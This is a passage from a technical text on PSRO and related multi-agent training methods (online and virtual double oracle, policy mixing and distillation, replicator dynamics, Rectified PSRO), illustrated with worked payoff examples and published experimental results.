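Step 3 of Anytime PSRO uses online learning, in which a player adjusts its mixture after every round of a repeated game. A common rule is multiplicative weights. Each policy starts with a weight of 1, and after each round the player updates it:

new weight = old weight · e^(−η · loss in that round)

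Each policy's probability is its share of the total weight, and η sets how fast the solver learns. Suppose the solver starts with S1, S2 and S3 equally likely, and η is 0.1 per percentage point. The equal mixture's worst case is 6.67 per cent, on G3. If the generator plays G3, the gaps for S1, S2 and S3 are 6, 2 and 12 per cent, and their new probabilities are 33, 49 and 18 per cent. The worst case falls to 5.15 per cent, now on G2, and the next round moves probability away from S1.

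The standard measure of progress is regret, the player's total loss minus the total loss of the single policy that would have done best over the same rounds. (This differs from regret in environment design, which compares results with the best achievable one.) In a zero-sum game, regret determines how exploitable the players' average mixtures are. One player's losses are the other's gains, so the payoffs they actually received cancel, leaving

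NashConv of the average mixtures = (solver's regret + generator's regret) / number of rounds

For payoffs between 0 and 1, multiplicative weights with a suitable η keeps regret below √(T·ln n / 2) after T rounds with n policies. With a million policies and 10,000 rounds, each player contributes at most about 0.026 to NashConv. The bound grows slowly with the number of policies because it depends on n only through the logarithm, but the algorithm must store and update a weight for each policy, which is impossible for poker strategies or neural networks.

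Online Double Oracle, which Dinh and colleagues introduced, keeps weights only for the policies found so far. In each round, a player updates these weights and then looks for a best response to the opponent's average play since the last addition. If the response is new, the player adds it, resets all the weights to be equal and starts a new average. With k₁ and k₂ policies in the final populations,

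NashConv ≤ √(k₁·ln k₁ / 2T) + √(k₂·ln k₂ / 2T)

With 20 policies per player and 100,000 rounds, the bound is about 0.035. The factor k comes from the resets, because the player relearns the probabilities each time a policy is added. For k = 20, this bound is tighter than the bound for multiplicative weights over the full set only if the full set has more than 20²⁰ (about 10²⁶) policies. The main advantage is that the player stores 20 weights instead of n.

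The bound is useful only if k stays small. Dinh and colleagues found that in random games with an equilibrium of fixed size, k levelled off as they added policies to the game. They have no proof that this happens in general, and in the worst case k equals the number of policies in the game. In the game where the larger number wins, with a bonus for winning by one, the equilibrium uses only one number, but double oracle can add almost all the numbers before finding it.

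Online Double Oracle also has an advantage over a fixed equilibrium mixture, which may gain little from weak opponents. When Dinh and colleagues limited one player in Kuhn and Leduc poker to 20 policies, Online Double Oracle soon won money from that player, while PSRO's winnings hardly changed. If the oracle returns responses within ε of the best, the method still approaches a pair of mixtures from which neither player can gain more than ε by switching strategy.

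### Giving a new policy a past

The reset discards everything the player has learned about the older policies. Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki propose Virtual Double Oracle, which instead gives each new policy the weight it would have had if it had been in the population from the start.

This does not require replaying the past. A policy's average loss depends only on how often the opponent played each of its policies, so its total loss over τ rounds is τ times its loss against the opponent's average mixture. One payoff calculation therefore gives the newcomer's weight:

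weight = e^(−η · τ · loss against the opponent's average mixture)

Suppose the solver's population is S1 and S2, and the generator has played G1 in six rounds and G2 in four. Against this history, the average gap is 4.2 per cent for S1, 5.4 per cent for S2 and 4.0 per cent for S3, so S3 is the best response. With η at 0.1, Virtual Double Oracle gives S1 a probability of 40 per cent, S2 12 per cent and S3 48 per cent. Online Double Oracle would give each a third.

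The reset is safer in this case because the reconstructed mixture has a gap of 8.4 per cent on G3, which the generator has not played yet, compared with 6.67 per cent for the equal mixture. After 100 rounds in the same proportions, S3 would enter with a probability of 88 per cent, and the gap on G3 would be 11.3 per cent. Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki call this over-concentration. Their discounted version divides η by a number β when it reconstructs the past. With β at 10, S3's share after 100 rounds would again be 48 per cent, and an infinite β gives the equal weights of Online Double Oracle.

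Their theorem counts how much each newcomer disturbs the mixture. A newcomer that enters with probability s has an insertion cost of ln(1/(1 − s)), which is 0.66 for a share of 48 per cent. Let C₁ and C₂ be the players' total insertion costs plus the logarithms of their starting population sizes. For payoffs between −1 and 1, the average mixtures then satisfy

restricted-game exploitability ≤ (C₁ + C₂)/(η·T) + η

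This bound assumes exact payoffs, a fixed η and populations that never lose a policy. If C₁ and C₂ are also at most c·k, where k is the size of the larger population, then with η = √(2ck/T) the bound becomes 2√(2ck/T).

On the same payoff scale and with populations of equal size, this is the bound for Online Double Oracle with c in place of ln k, so the improvement depends on c. Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki measured values of c up to 1.03 in Leduc poker, where the population grew to about 130 policies. Since ln 130 is 4.87, the new bound would be a little less than half the old one. In random games with 250 policies per player, c reached 3.96, so the new bound is better only for populations of more than about 52. These measurements used a fixed η of 1/11 instead of the value in the formula, so they make the condition plausible but do not establish it.

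The experiments gave mixed results. The table shows exploitability, calculated as half of NashConv divided by the largest payoff, after 200 best-response searches for each player. In the rows marked "noisy", the oracle replaced about one in ten of the best response's choices with random ones. Blotto is a game in which players divide coins among several battlefields.

| Game and oracle | Online Double Oracle | Virtual Double Oracle | Discounted version (best β) | Double oracle |
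|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc, exact | 0.0142 | 0.0097 | 0.0099 (2) | 0.0048 |
| Leduc, noisy | 0.0218 | 0.0307 | 0.0166 (50) | not tested |
| Goofspiel-4, exact | 0.172 | 0.130 | 0.113 (50) | 0.012 |
| Goofspiel-4, noisy | 0.208 | 0.300 | 0.155 (50) | not tested |
| Blotto, exact | 0.0260 | 0.0915 | 0.0086 (2) | about 0 |
| Blotto, noisy | 0.0255 | 0.0907 | 0.0064 (5) | not tested |

With exact responses, the undiscounted method beat Online Double Oracle in five of the six games tested, but in Blotto its exploitability was more than three times as high. With noisy responses, which are closer to what neural networks provide, it also did worse in Leduc and Goofspiel. The discounted version beat Online Double Oracle in every test, but Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki chose β after seeing the results. A user would have to choose β in advance, and there is no theoretical rule for choosing it.

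Ordinary double oracle, which solved every restricted game exactly, had the lowest exploitability in all six games. Online methods are therefore mainly useful when solving the restricted game exactly takes too much computation or the payoffs are not available in a table.

### Drawing a policy or averaging actions

The calculations so far assume that the player draws one policy at the start of each game and keeps it to the end. The average loss is then the weighted average of the members' losses. The player could instead average the members' action probabilities at every step and sample an action from the result. This produces a different policy, which can do worse than every member.

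Suppose a route has two decisions, each with the options left and right. Solver A always goes left twice, and solver B always goes right twice. Both routes have a gap of 4 per cent, while a route that combines a left with a right has a gap of 20 per cent. Drawing A or B with equal probability gives an average gap of 4 per cent. If the player averages action probabilities instead, each decision is left or right with equal probability, so half of the routes are mismatched. The average gap is then

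½·4 + ½·20 = 12 per cent.

The error arises at the second decision. After a left turn, only A could have been the drawn solver, but the average still gives B half the weight. Heinrich and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*, give a formula that corrects this. For two solvers drawn with probabilities p_A and p_B, the probability of action a in situation s is

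[p_A·x_A(s)·π_A(a, s) + p_B·x_B(s)·π_B(a, s)] / [p_A·x_A(s) + p_B·x_B(s)]

Here π_A(a, s) is the probability that A chooses a in s, and x_A(s) is the product of the probabilities that A gave to the player's own earlier actions. After a left turn, x_A is 1 and x_B is 0, so the formula gives A's probabilities. If A instead went left 90 per cent of the time and B 10 per cent, A would get nine times the weight of B after that turn.

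With these weights, a single policy can reproduce the drawn mixture exactly, provided that the player has perfect recall, meaning it remembers everything it has seen and done. *On the Complexity of the Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games* (2025) states Harold Kuhn's 1953 result that, under this condition, every mixture over policies has an equivalent policy that chooses randomly at each step. An equivalent may not exist if the player forgets. If the player in the two-turn example forgot its first turn before making the second, no single set of probabilities could produce only left-left and right-right in equal numbers. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) constructs a similar example for an agent that forgets some of what it knew earlier.

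In route planning, Wang and colleagues combine their solvers by averaging them step by step, using the equilibrium's probabilities as fixed weights. The equilibrium's guarantee applies to drawing one solver at random with those probabilities, and does not automatically carry over to the combined solver.

On a fixed distribution of test problems, averaging the solvers' action probabilities at each decision can beat the best single solver, but drawing one solver at random for each problem cannot. Suppose a route has two decisions, each with one correct choice. Solver A chooses correctly 90 per cent of the time at the first decision and 40 per cent at the second, and solver B does the reverse. Each gets both right 36 per cent of the time. The averaged solver makes each choice correctly 65 per cent of the time, so it gets both right about 42 per cent of the time. If each decision has two options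 and all three solvers always take the more probable one, A and B make one mistake each and the averaged solver makes none.

If a combined solver beats every member of its population on a fixed test set, the improvement must come from a change in its actions and is not evidence for the mixture's worst-case guarantee.

Route planners, unlike poker players, can also run every solver on the same map and keep the shortest trip. In the three-by-three example, this gives an average gap of at most 1 per cent on G1, 3 per cent on G2 and 2 per cent on G3. The worst case is therefore at most 3 per cent instead of 4.83, but planners need enough time to run all three solvers. The mixture is useful when there is time to run only one.

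### Q-mixing and distillation

Q-mixing also combines learned policies, but it is designed to play well against a given mixture of opponents rather than to lower the worst-case loss. A Q-value is an estimate of the total future reward after taking an action. Smith, Anthony and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Play Against Any Mixture of Opponents*, train a separate set of Q-values against each opponent and average them, weighting each set by the probability of meeting that opponent. The agent then chooses the action with the highest average.

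The weights thus describe the opponent's mixture, whereas an equilibrium mixture over solvers describes how often to play each solver. Q-mixing approximates a best response to a mixture of opponents, but that response may itself be easy to exploit. In the three-by-three game, for example, S1 is a best response to the generator's equilibrium mixture but has a worst case of 9 per cent.

If a game has only one decision, Q-mixing gives the exact best response. Over several steps it is an approximation, because the opponent's moves may reveal its policy, and Q-mixing ignores what the agent will learn later. Smith and colleagues tested it in a small football game against 860 mixtures of five opponents. It did slightly better than an agent trained for the same number of steps against the equal mixture, though its results varied more. In a second game, adding a network that predicted the opponent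 from what the agent could see improved the average result, but wrong predictions made the results vary much more.

*Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response* (2021) uses the same averaging to merge several policies into one within PSRO. This is quick, but the weights do not depend on earlier actions, so the merged policy may not behave the same way as drawing one policy from the mixture and playing it.

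Running many networks at every step also takes time and memory. Distillation avoids this by training a single network, the student, to imitate the combined policy. Smith and colleagues trained a student the size of one of the original networks on data they had already collected, and it performed as well as Q-mixing, with slightly more variation. This student imitates an averaged policy, so it reproduces that policy's behaviour, including any mismatched plans.

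Distilling a mixture that draws one policy per game requires training data from whole games. For each game, the program draws a policy with its probability in the mixture, and the student learns to predict that policy's actions. The student then weights the policies correctly without calculating the weights, because each policy contributes data only in situations that it reaches. Heinrich and Silver used this idea in neural fictitious self-play, where one network learns best responses and a second imitates the average of all past ones. In Leduc poker, training diverged when the second network learned only from recent games, so its memory has to hold a random sample of the whole history.

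The student must also keep choosing its actions at random. Suppose S1, S2 and S3 never randomise and each start with a different move. A student of the 8:16:5 mixture that always takes the most probable action would follow S2 on every move, because S2 has a probability of 55 per cent. Its worst-case loss would be 7 per cent instead of 4.83 per cent.

Imitation errors can also weaken the guarantee. Deep CFR, an earlier method, produces a long series of poker strategies whose weighted average approaches an equilibrium, then distils that average by training an extra network to imitate it. *Single Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Steinberger, 2019) compared this with storing all the networks in the series and drawing one for each game, giving later networks more weight.

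He proved that drawing reproduces the average exactly if the stored networks are accurate, and that an opponent cannot distinguish it from calculating the average explicitly. Even a perfect imitator may not match the average, because its training memory is finite and may miss rare situations. In a large poker game, the drawn and distilled strategies differed more as a hand went on. The summed differences between their action probabilities averaged 0.012 at the first decision and 0.175 after five actions. The drawn strategy also beat the distilled one in direct matches and had lower exploitability in Leduc, although the difference was smaller in a version with more cards and bets.

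Drawing runs only one network per game, so it is as fast as a single policy. It requires storing all the networks, but in the large poker game they took up only 120 megabytes, while training the imitator took about 25 gigabytes of memory per player. Distillation saves little storage for networks of that size. It is more attractive when the networks are large or the device that runs them has room for only one.

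## Overfitting to the opponents already in the population

Mixing policies helps only if the population contains policies worth mixing. Each new policy learns from opponents already in the population, so it may do well against them and badly against others. This can happen when two agents train only with each other, or when the restricted equilibrium assigns almost all the training games to a few members of a large population.

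### Agents that train with a single partner

Lanctot and colleagues devised a test for agents that learn together. They ran the same experiment several times, changing only the seed of the random number generator. In each run, two agents learned by playing each other. The researchers then paired the first player from each run with the second player from every run and recorded the pair's combined reward, averaged over 100 episodes. Five runs, for example, would give a five-by-five table, with 5 pairs on the diagonal that trained together and 20 pairs of strangers elsewhere. If D is the mean reward on the diagonal and O is the mean of the other entries, then

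proportional loss = (D − O) / D

Lanctot and colleagues call this effect joint-policy correlation. The unfamiliar partners learned by the same method in the same environment, so the loss shows how much the agents depend on the behaviour of the particular partner they trained with.

Most of the tests used laser tag, in which two agents move around a map and see only the area near them. An agent scores by hitting the other with a light beam, and an agent hit twice returns to a starting point. In two other games, the agents collected apples or walked to their destinations. The table compares agents that learned independently with agents from a ten-level deep cognitive hierarchy, the parallel approximation of PSRO.

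| Game | Independent: same run | Independent: different runs | Loss | Hierarchy: same run | Hierarchy: different runs | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, map 2 | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34% | 28.20 | 26.63 | 6% |
| Laser tag, map 3 | 23.06 | 9.06 | 61% | 27.00 | 23.45 | 13% |
| Laser tag, map 4 | 20.15 | 5.71 | 72% | 18.72 | 15.90 | 15% |
| Apples | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.3% | 139.70 | 138.74 | 0.7% |
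| Destinations | 108.73 | 106.32 | 2% | 90.15 | 91.49 | −1% |

These losses are calculated from the mean rewards. For map 3, the paper reports losses of 62.5 and 8.2 per cent, which do not match its mean rewards.

The loss for independent learners grows with the size of the map, as the agents see a smaller part of it. On map 4, agents trained with the hierarchy scored almost three times as much as independent learners when paired with partners from a different run, and only 7 per cent less when paired with partners from the same run. There was almost no overfitting where the agents had little need to react to each other. In one such case, the game with destinations, the hierarchy's agents scored 17 per cent less than independent learners.

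Most of the improvement came from the first few levels. On map 4, the loss was 24.6 per cent with three levels, 15.6 per cent with five and 15.0 per cent with ten. Lanctot and colleagues also tested the highest-level policy alone and concluded that the mixture matters. The policy's loss was higher than the mixture's on maps 2 and 3 (14.7 and 27 per cent) but lower on map 4 (11.8 per cent). The benefit therefore came largely from training against many opponents and only partly from mixing policies afterwards.

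Joint-policy correlation does not measure exploitability. The combined reward is informative in laser tag because the agent that gets hit loses no points. In a zero-sum game, the combined reward would always be zero, so the test has to score each player separately, as the paper's more general version does. The agents from other runs are also all trained by the same method. If every run of rock-paper-scissors produced an agent that always plays rock, the test would show no drop in reward, even though an agent that always plays paper would beat all of them.

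### What the restricted equilibrium leaves out

A population does not prevent overfitting if the training mixture excludes most of it. A restricted equilibrium gives no probability to a generator that does poorly against the current solver mixture. That is reasonable for the current mixture, which already performs well against that generator. But the next solver is a different policy, and it never trains against the excluded generator.

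This happens in round 2 of the worked run of double oracle. The solver's population is S1, and the generator's is G1 and G2. S1 has a gap of 1 per cent on G1 and 9 per cent on G2, so the generator's equilibrium strategy is to play only G2. The solver's best response is S2, which has a gap of 3 per cent on G2 and 7 per cent on G1. If the generator played G1 with probability y, S2's average gap would be 3 + 4y per cent. S3 has a gap of 4 per cent on both known generators, so it would be the best response if y were above 0.25.

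Exact double oracle corrects the omission in round 3, when the equilibrium includes G1 again. This takes extra rounds, each of which may require training a large neural network.

Lanctot and colleagues point out that a neural network trained to respond to an equilibrium may also fail to generalise to parts of the game that equilibrium play never reaches. If no training opponent makes a certain bet, the learner's reward does not depend on how it would answer that bet, so its answer may be arbitrary even if the policy is an exact best response to the training mixture.

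Fictitious play avoids the omission by giving all past policies an equal share of the training games, but it ignores the payoffs, so weak opponents get as many games as strong ones. Projected and regularised replicator dynamics are compromises between equal shares and an exact equilibrium.

### Projected replicator dynamics

Replicator dynamics come from evolutionary biology, where they describe how types that reproduce faster than average spread through a population. Applied to a mixture, the rule is

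change in x_k = δ · x_k · (payoff of policy k − average payoff of the mixture)

Here x_k is the probability of policy k, δ is the step size, and the payoffs are measured against the opponent's current mixture. Both players adjust their mixtures at the same time.

In round 2, the solver can only play S1, so only the generator's mixture changes. The updates in the table start from equal probabilities and use a step size of 0.05. Restricted NashConv is in percentage points.

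| Step | Probability of G1 | Restricted NashConv | Solver's best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 4.00 | S3 |
| 1 | 40% | 3.20 | S3 |
| 2 | 30% | 2.43 | S3 |
| 3 | 22% | 1.76 | S2 |
| 4 | 15% | 1.21 | S2 |
| Limit | 0% | 0 | S2 |

Lanctot and colleagues added a floor to the probabilities. If a player has K + 1 policies, each must keep a probability of at least

γ / (K + 1)

where γ lies between 0 and 1. Whenever a step takes a probability below the floor, the method replaces the mixture with the nearest one that satisfies all the floors. With γ at 0.4, the floor for two policies is 20 per cent. In the example, the fourth step would reduce G1 to 15 per cent, so the method sets it back to 20.

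The floors add up to γ for any population size. With 20 policies and γ at 0.4, each policy gets between 2 and 62 per cent. A policy that the exact equilibrium would leave out then appears in about 5,000 of the 250,000 games in a training round. Setting γ to 0 removes the floor, and setting it to 1 makes all the probabilities equal.

In the example, a floor of 20 per cent does not change the best response, because S2's average gap against that mixture is 3.8 per cent, still below S3's 4 per cent. γ would have to exceed 0.5 to change the best response.

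Lanctot and colleagues compared several values of γ in Leduc poker, using the parallel version of PSRO. The highest value they report, 0.4, gave the lowest NashConv, and projected replicator dynamics did better than the two other rules they tried for setting the mixture. Against fixed opponents, a γ of 0.1 won the most, and the choice of rule hardly mattered.

A floor helps during training but can harm the mixture that the agent finally plays. PSRO often starts with a random policy, and a floor forces the agent to keep using it. The final mixture can be calculated separately, without a floor.

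### Stopping at a chosen regret

Wang and Wellman (2023), in *Regularization for Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, proposed another way to keep the training mixture broad. Their regularised replicator dynamics impose no minimum probability and stop before the mixture gets close to an equilibrium:

1. Give all of a player's policies the same probability.
2. Calculate how much the players could gain in total by switching within the restricted game. Wang and Wellman call this total regret, and it is the same as restricted NashConv.
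3. If the regret is no more than a chosen threshold λ, stop and use the current mixtures for training.
4. Otherwise take one step of the replicator dynamics and return to step 2.

The dynamics may never reach the threshold because they can circle around an equilibrium. The program therefore also stops after a maximum number of steps and returns the mixtures with the lowest regret it has found.

With λ at 2.5 percentage points, the procedure would stop at step 2 in the table above. G1 would keep a probability of 30 per cent, and the solver would learn S3. With λ at 4 points or more, the procedure would stop immediately and train the solver against opponents with equal probabilities. With λ close to zero, the solver would learn S2, as in double oracle.

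A threshold on regret adapts to each restricted game, unlike a fixed number of steps. Wang and Wellman found in Leduc poker that the number of steps needed to reach the threshold was highest in the middle of a run. The threshold also gave better results than the best fixed number of steps. But the threshold λ has the same units as the payoffs, so a good value for one game may be too strict or too loose for another.

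In two-player Leduc poker, Wang and Wellman tested thresholds up to 0.6. All the positive thresholds they plotted led to lower final regret than double oracle, and the best was 0.35. Performance improved and then worsened as the threshold λ, and with it the amount of regularisation, increased. With a threshold of 0.5, the method also improved faster than double oracle and fictitious play in tabular versions of Hex, Connect Four, 4×4 Go and a form of tic-tac-toe in which a completed line loses.

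Their comparison with projected replicator dynamics is less informative. Regularised dynamics did much better in Leduc, but the projected version's minimum probability for each policy was only 10⁻¹⁰. A policy with that probability would almost never appear in training, so the experiment compared early stopping with a nearly exact solution. It did not test the much higher minimums that Lanctot and colleagues had found useful.

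Early stopping also weakens the convergence guarantee. If the game is finite, the best responses are exact and the dynamics can always reach λ, Wang and Wellman prove that the populations eventually contain a pair of mixtures with a total regret of at most λ in the full game. This holds because the run stops adding policies only when the best responses to the current mixtures are already in the populations, and switching to those responses gains at most λ. The populations may contain better mixtures, but this isn't guaranteed. A user who wants an exact equilibrium can switch to double oracle near the end of the run.

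### Why a less exact solution can be a better target

An exact solver puts probability on whichever policies have the best payoffs in the restricted game, even if their advantage is small or would disappear against an opponent not yet found. Stopping early limits how far the mixture can move towards those policies.

Round 4 of the worked run is a clear example of this overfitting. The generator still lacks G3, and the exact solution is S3 alone. The table compares that solution with two less exact mixtures.

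| Solver's mixture | Worst case on G1 and G2 | Worst case in the full game |
|---|---|---|
| S1, S2 and S3 equally often | 5.33 | 6.67 |
| Halfway between equal probabilities and S3 alone | 4.67 | 9.33 |
| S3 alone | 4.00 | 12.00 |

As the solution of the restricted game improves, the worst case in the full game gets worse, because S3 does badly on G3.

Wang and Wellman found the same pattern in Leduc poker. Throughout a run, their early-stopped mixtures had much lower regret in the full game than the exact equilibria of the same restricted games. They repeated the comparison on populations that PSRO had built with exact equilibria, and the early-stopped mixtures again had lower regret. This suggests that the difference came from stopping early, not from better populations.

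Training against a mixture that is hard to exploit in the full game is useful because a response that beats it is more likely to be a real improvement. However, this does not always hold. In round 3 of the worked run, the exact solution has a worst case of 5 per cent, while playing S1 and S2 equally often has a worst case of 6 per cent.

Training against the mixture with the lowest possible regret in the full game is not the best approach either. Wang and Wellman tried this in small games where they could calculate that mixture. It converged slightly faster than double oracle from three of four starting points in Kuhn poker, but could be slower in some other games, such as Blotto. The mixture may hardly change when a new policy is added, in which case the next round trains against nearly the same opponents and produces a similar policy.

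They illustrate both problems with a game in which each player has 1,000 policies. The game is not zero-sum, but it shows how a small change to the training mixture can save hundreds of rounds. Policy 1,000 is far better than any other when both players use it, but the populations contain only policies 1 and 2. The table shows the payoffs for three policies that could be added. Blank entries are payoffs that the argument doesn't need.

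| Training opponent | Its total regret in the full game | Policy 3 earns | Policy 500 earns | Policy 1,000 earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 0.022 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.005 |
| Policy 2, the restricted equilibrium | 0.200 | 0.200 | | 0.199 |
| Both equally often | 0.149 | 0.100 | | 0.102 |

Against the exact equilibrium, policy 3 scores 0.001 more than policy 1,000, so double oracle adds policy 3. It then adds policies 4, 5 and so on through the whole list. Against policy 1, which has the lowest regret of the three targets, the learner finds policy 500, and later rounds keep finding similar policies. Only the equal mixture leads the learner directly to policy 1,000. That mixture has a restricted regret of about 0.056, so regularised dynamics with any threshold above that would train against it.

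### The same fault in poker abstraction

Poker researchers ran into this problem before PSRO existed. Texas hold'em was too large to solve directly, so they grouped similar hands and required players to play every hand in a group the same way. They solved this smaller game, called an abstraction, and used its solution to play the full game.

Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues (2009), in *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games*, found that dividing the hands in Leduc poker into finer groups sometimes made the resulting strategy more exploitable in the real game, even though a more detailed abstraction ought to give a better strategy. The same effect appears in the worked run, where adding S3 in round 4 gives the solver more choice but raises the worst case of its restricted equilibrium from 5 to 12 per cent.

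*Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* (Johanson et al., 2011) found a similar effect in limit Texas hold'em without changing the abstraction. As the program spent longer solving the abstract game, exploitability kept falling within that game, but in real poker it fell at first and then began to rise.

The cause is the same as in PSRO. In the abstract game, the opponent cannot distinguish hands within a group, so some strategies are safe there that a real opponent could punish. An approximate solution captures the main features of good play, and further solving then exploits details that exist only in the abstract game. Leaving out generator G3 in round 4 has the same effect as grouping hands in the poker abstraction, because S3 is safe only while the opponent cannot use G3.

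These failures occur only when the opponent is restricted, so the exact version of Anytime PSRO avoids them by letting the opponent use any policy. A poker abstraction normally stays fixed, so its errors remain, whereas PSRO can add G3 in the next round if its oracle finds it.

### Code written against too few opponents

Hennes and colleagues suspected a similar problem in 2026, when they used a language model to write policies for repeated rock-paper-scissors. The model's instructions included the code of opponents from the restricted equilibrium, or a description of how they played. To keep the instructions short, the researchers tested one filter that kept only opponents above a minimum probability and another that kept the five most probable. With either filter, the program still scored new policies against the full equilibrium mixture.

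The table shows the average return against the 43 test programs minus the largest average loss to any of them. In the rows marked "refined", the model could revise a losing policy up to ten times.

| Policy | Information about opponents | No filter | Five most probable | Minimum probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refined | Code | 84.5 | 122.1 | −125.8 |
| Refined | Descriptions | 67.7 | −44.3 | −26.4 |
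| Single attempt | Code | −54.3 | 30.9 | 7.4 |
| Single attempt | Descriptions | 63.5 | 55.8 | 46.9 |

With refinement and code, showing the model five opponents instead of only those above the minimum probability raised the average return from 57.3 to 159.8 and reduced the largest loss from 183.2 to 37.7. Hennes and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. The equilibrium often puts most of its probability on the newest successful policy, so the minimum-probability filter may leave only one opponent to show the model. The model then writes a policy that beats this opponent but is brittle against others.

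They did not test this explanation directly, for example by counting the opponents in each set of instructions. The five-opponent filter had the higher score in three of the four comparisons, but two of those differences were small relative to the variation between runs. When the model read descriptions and could refine its policies, the five-opponent filter did worse, and using no filter worked best.

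With the minimum-probability filter, refined policies scored lower than single attempts, whether the model read code or descriptions. This is some further evidence that refinement made the policies fit a narrow target more closely, although the results varied so much between runs that chance could explain part of the difference.

### What broader training mixtures cannot fix

A broader mixture covers more of the known opponents, but it contains no information about unknown ones. In round 2 of the worked run, it leads the solver to S3 instead of S2. S3 is better across G1 and G2, but on G3, which nobody has found yet, it has a gap of 12 per cent, compared with 2 per cent for S2. S2, the narrower response, would have been the better addition, because the best mixture of S1 and S2 has a worst case of 5 per cent in the full game, compared with 7.64 per cent for S1 and S3.

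Zhang and colleagues also found that these remedies can fail. They ran PSRO in 13-card Goofspiel for about 154 million steps per method. The final estimated population exploitability was 0.366 with projected replicator dynamics, 0.230 with equal probabilities and 0.193 with the exact restricted equilibrium. Projected dynamics also did worse than the exact equilibrium in two other variants of PSRO. The paper's parameter tables do not give the floor. A floor should produce a mixture between the equilibrium and equal probabilities, so a result worse than both may reflect how the researchers ran the dynamics. They did not test regularised dynamics.

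Zhang and colleagues also prove a limit on every rule that calculates the training mixture from the restricted payoff table alone, including both kinds of replicator dynamics. For any such rule and any number N, there is a symmetric zero-sum game with N policies in which PSRO, even with exact best responses, either never finds an equilibrium or has to add all N policies before it finds one.

The proof constructs a game to suit the given rule. Each time the rule produces a new mixture, the game is given a policy that is the best response to that mixture, beats all earlier policies and was not the best response to any earlier mixture. The last policy beats all the others, so the equilibrium is to play it alone, and PSRO finds it last. If the rule stops producing mixtures that lead to new policies, PSRO never reaches the equilibrium.

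These games are not necessarily hard for other rules. Zhang and colleagues show that, in some of them, a rule designed for the specific game could find an equilibrium with S policies in at most S + 2 rounds. But designing such a rule requires knowing the payoffs of policies that are not yet in the population.

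## Choosing which policy to add next

PSRO adds the policy that does best against its current training mixture. But the population has to produce a final mixture that is hard to exploit, and that policy may contribute little to it. So some researchers reward new policies for differing from old ones. Others add policies that randomise, or compare several candidates before choosing one.

### What a new policy has to do

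Let u be the worst-case gap of the best mixture over the solver's population. By the minimax theorem, there is a mixture q of all possible generators against which every solver in the population has a gap of at least u. Adding a new solver can lower the worst-case gap only if the new solver's gap against q is below u. Otherwise, every mixture over the enlarged population still has a gap of at least u against q. If q is the only generator mixture with this property for the original population, a new solver with a gap below u against q always lowers the worst-case gap. Zhang and colleagues use this test in one of their proofs.

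In round 3 of the worked run, the population is S1 and S2, u is 5 per cent, and q plays G1 and G2 equally often. S3 has a gap of 4 per cent against q, so adding it lowers the worst case to 4.83 per cent.

A solver's advantage against q does not determine how much adding the solver helps. Suppose the population is S1 alone, so that u is 9 per cent and q is G2, and that a fourth solver, S4, has gaps of 12, 2 and 2 per cent on G1, G2 and G3.

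| Solver added to S1 | Its gap on G2 | Worst case of the best mixture |
|---|---|---|
| S4 | 2 | 5.89 |
| S2 | 3 | 5.00 |
| S3 | 4 | 7.64 |

S4 is the best response to G2, but S2 is the better addition because it does less badly on G1.

A policy may be useful without beating the current mixture. McAleer, Fox and colleagues (2020) proved in *Pipeline PSRO* that when the population in a symmetric game lacks some of the policies in an equilibrium, at least one of the missing policies does not lose to the restricted equilibrium. That policy may only draw, in which case a search for the largest win would pass over it.

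### Rectified PSRO and its counterexample

Balduzzi and colleagues wanted populations whose members win in different ways. Let φ(i, j) be what policy i wins on average from policy j, and let p_i be the probability of i in the restricted equilibrium. They define effective diversity as

d = sum over i and j of p_i·p_j·max(φ(i, j), 0)

The measure d counts only wins between policies that the equilibrium uses. In rock-paper-scissors, three of the nine pairings are wins of 1, and each pairing has a weight of 1/9, so d is 1/3.

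For each policy in the restricted equilibrium, Rectified PSRO trains a new policy against the equilibrium policies that the old one beats or draws with. It leaves out the opponents that beat the old policy because training against them can produce something the population already has. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, rock trained against paper would become more like scissors.

Balduzzi and colleagues tested the method in Blotto, with ten coins and three battlefields, and in a continuous game of the same kind. Given the same number of oracle calls, its populations beat those from self-play and from PSRO with either equilibrium or equal probabilities. These contests involved only policies the methods had found, so they did not measure exploitability. Balduzzi and colleagues also warn that if every policy has its own weakness, the method can produce a large population of narrow specialists.

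In *Pipeline PSRO*, McAleer and colleagues constructed a game in which Rectified PSRO stops too early. It is rock-paper-scissors with a fourth policy, W, that beats each of the others by 0.4, so the equilibrium is to play W alone.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 | −0.4 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 | −0.4 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 | −0.4 |
| W | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

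With exact best responses and rock as the starting policy, the run has three rounds:

1. The best response to rock is paper, which earns 1, while W earns 0.4.
2. The restricted equilibrium is to play paper, and the best response is scissors.
3. The restricted equilibrium now plays each policy one third of the time. Rock's training opponents are rock and scissors in equal shares. Rock earns 0.5 against them and W earns 0.4, so the best response is rock. In the same way, paper and scissors produce copies of themselves, and the run ends.

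W would win 0.4 per game against the final mixture. Ordinary PSRO finds W in round 3, because W earns 0.4 against the whole mixture and the other policies earn 0. Effective diversity is misleading in this game because adding W lowers it from 1/3 to 0, even though exploitability also falls from 0.4 to 0. Diversity falls because the equilibrium then uses a single policy.

Rectified PSRO also failed in other games. It rarely converged to an approximate equilibrium in random symmetric games with 60 policies, and it never reached low exploitability in Leduc poker.

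### Why diverse payoffs can mislead

Later methods train one best response as usual but add a bonus to the quantity that the learner maximises:

payoff against the training mixture + λ · difference from the existing population

The number λ sets the size of the bonus. Many of these methods compare policies by their payoffs against the opponent's population. Each policy has a list of these payoffs, and the gamescape is the set of all weighted averages of the existing policies' lists. A new policy counts as different if its list lies outside the gamescape.

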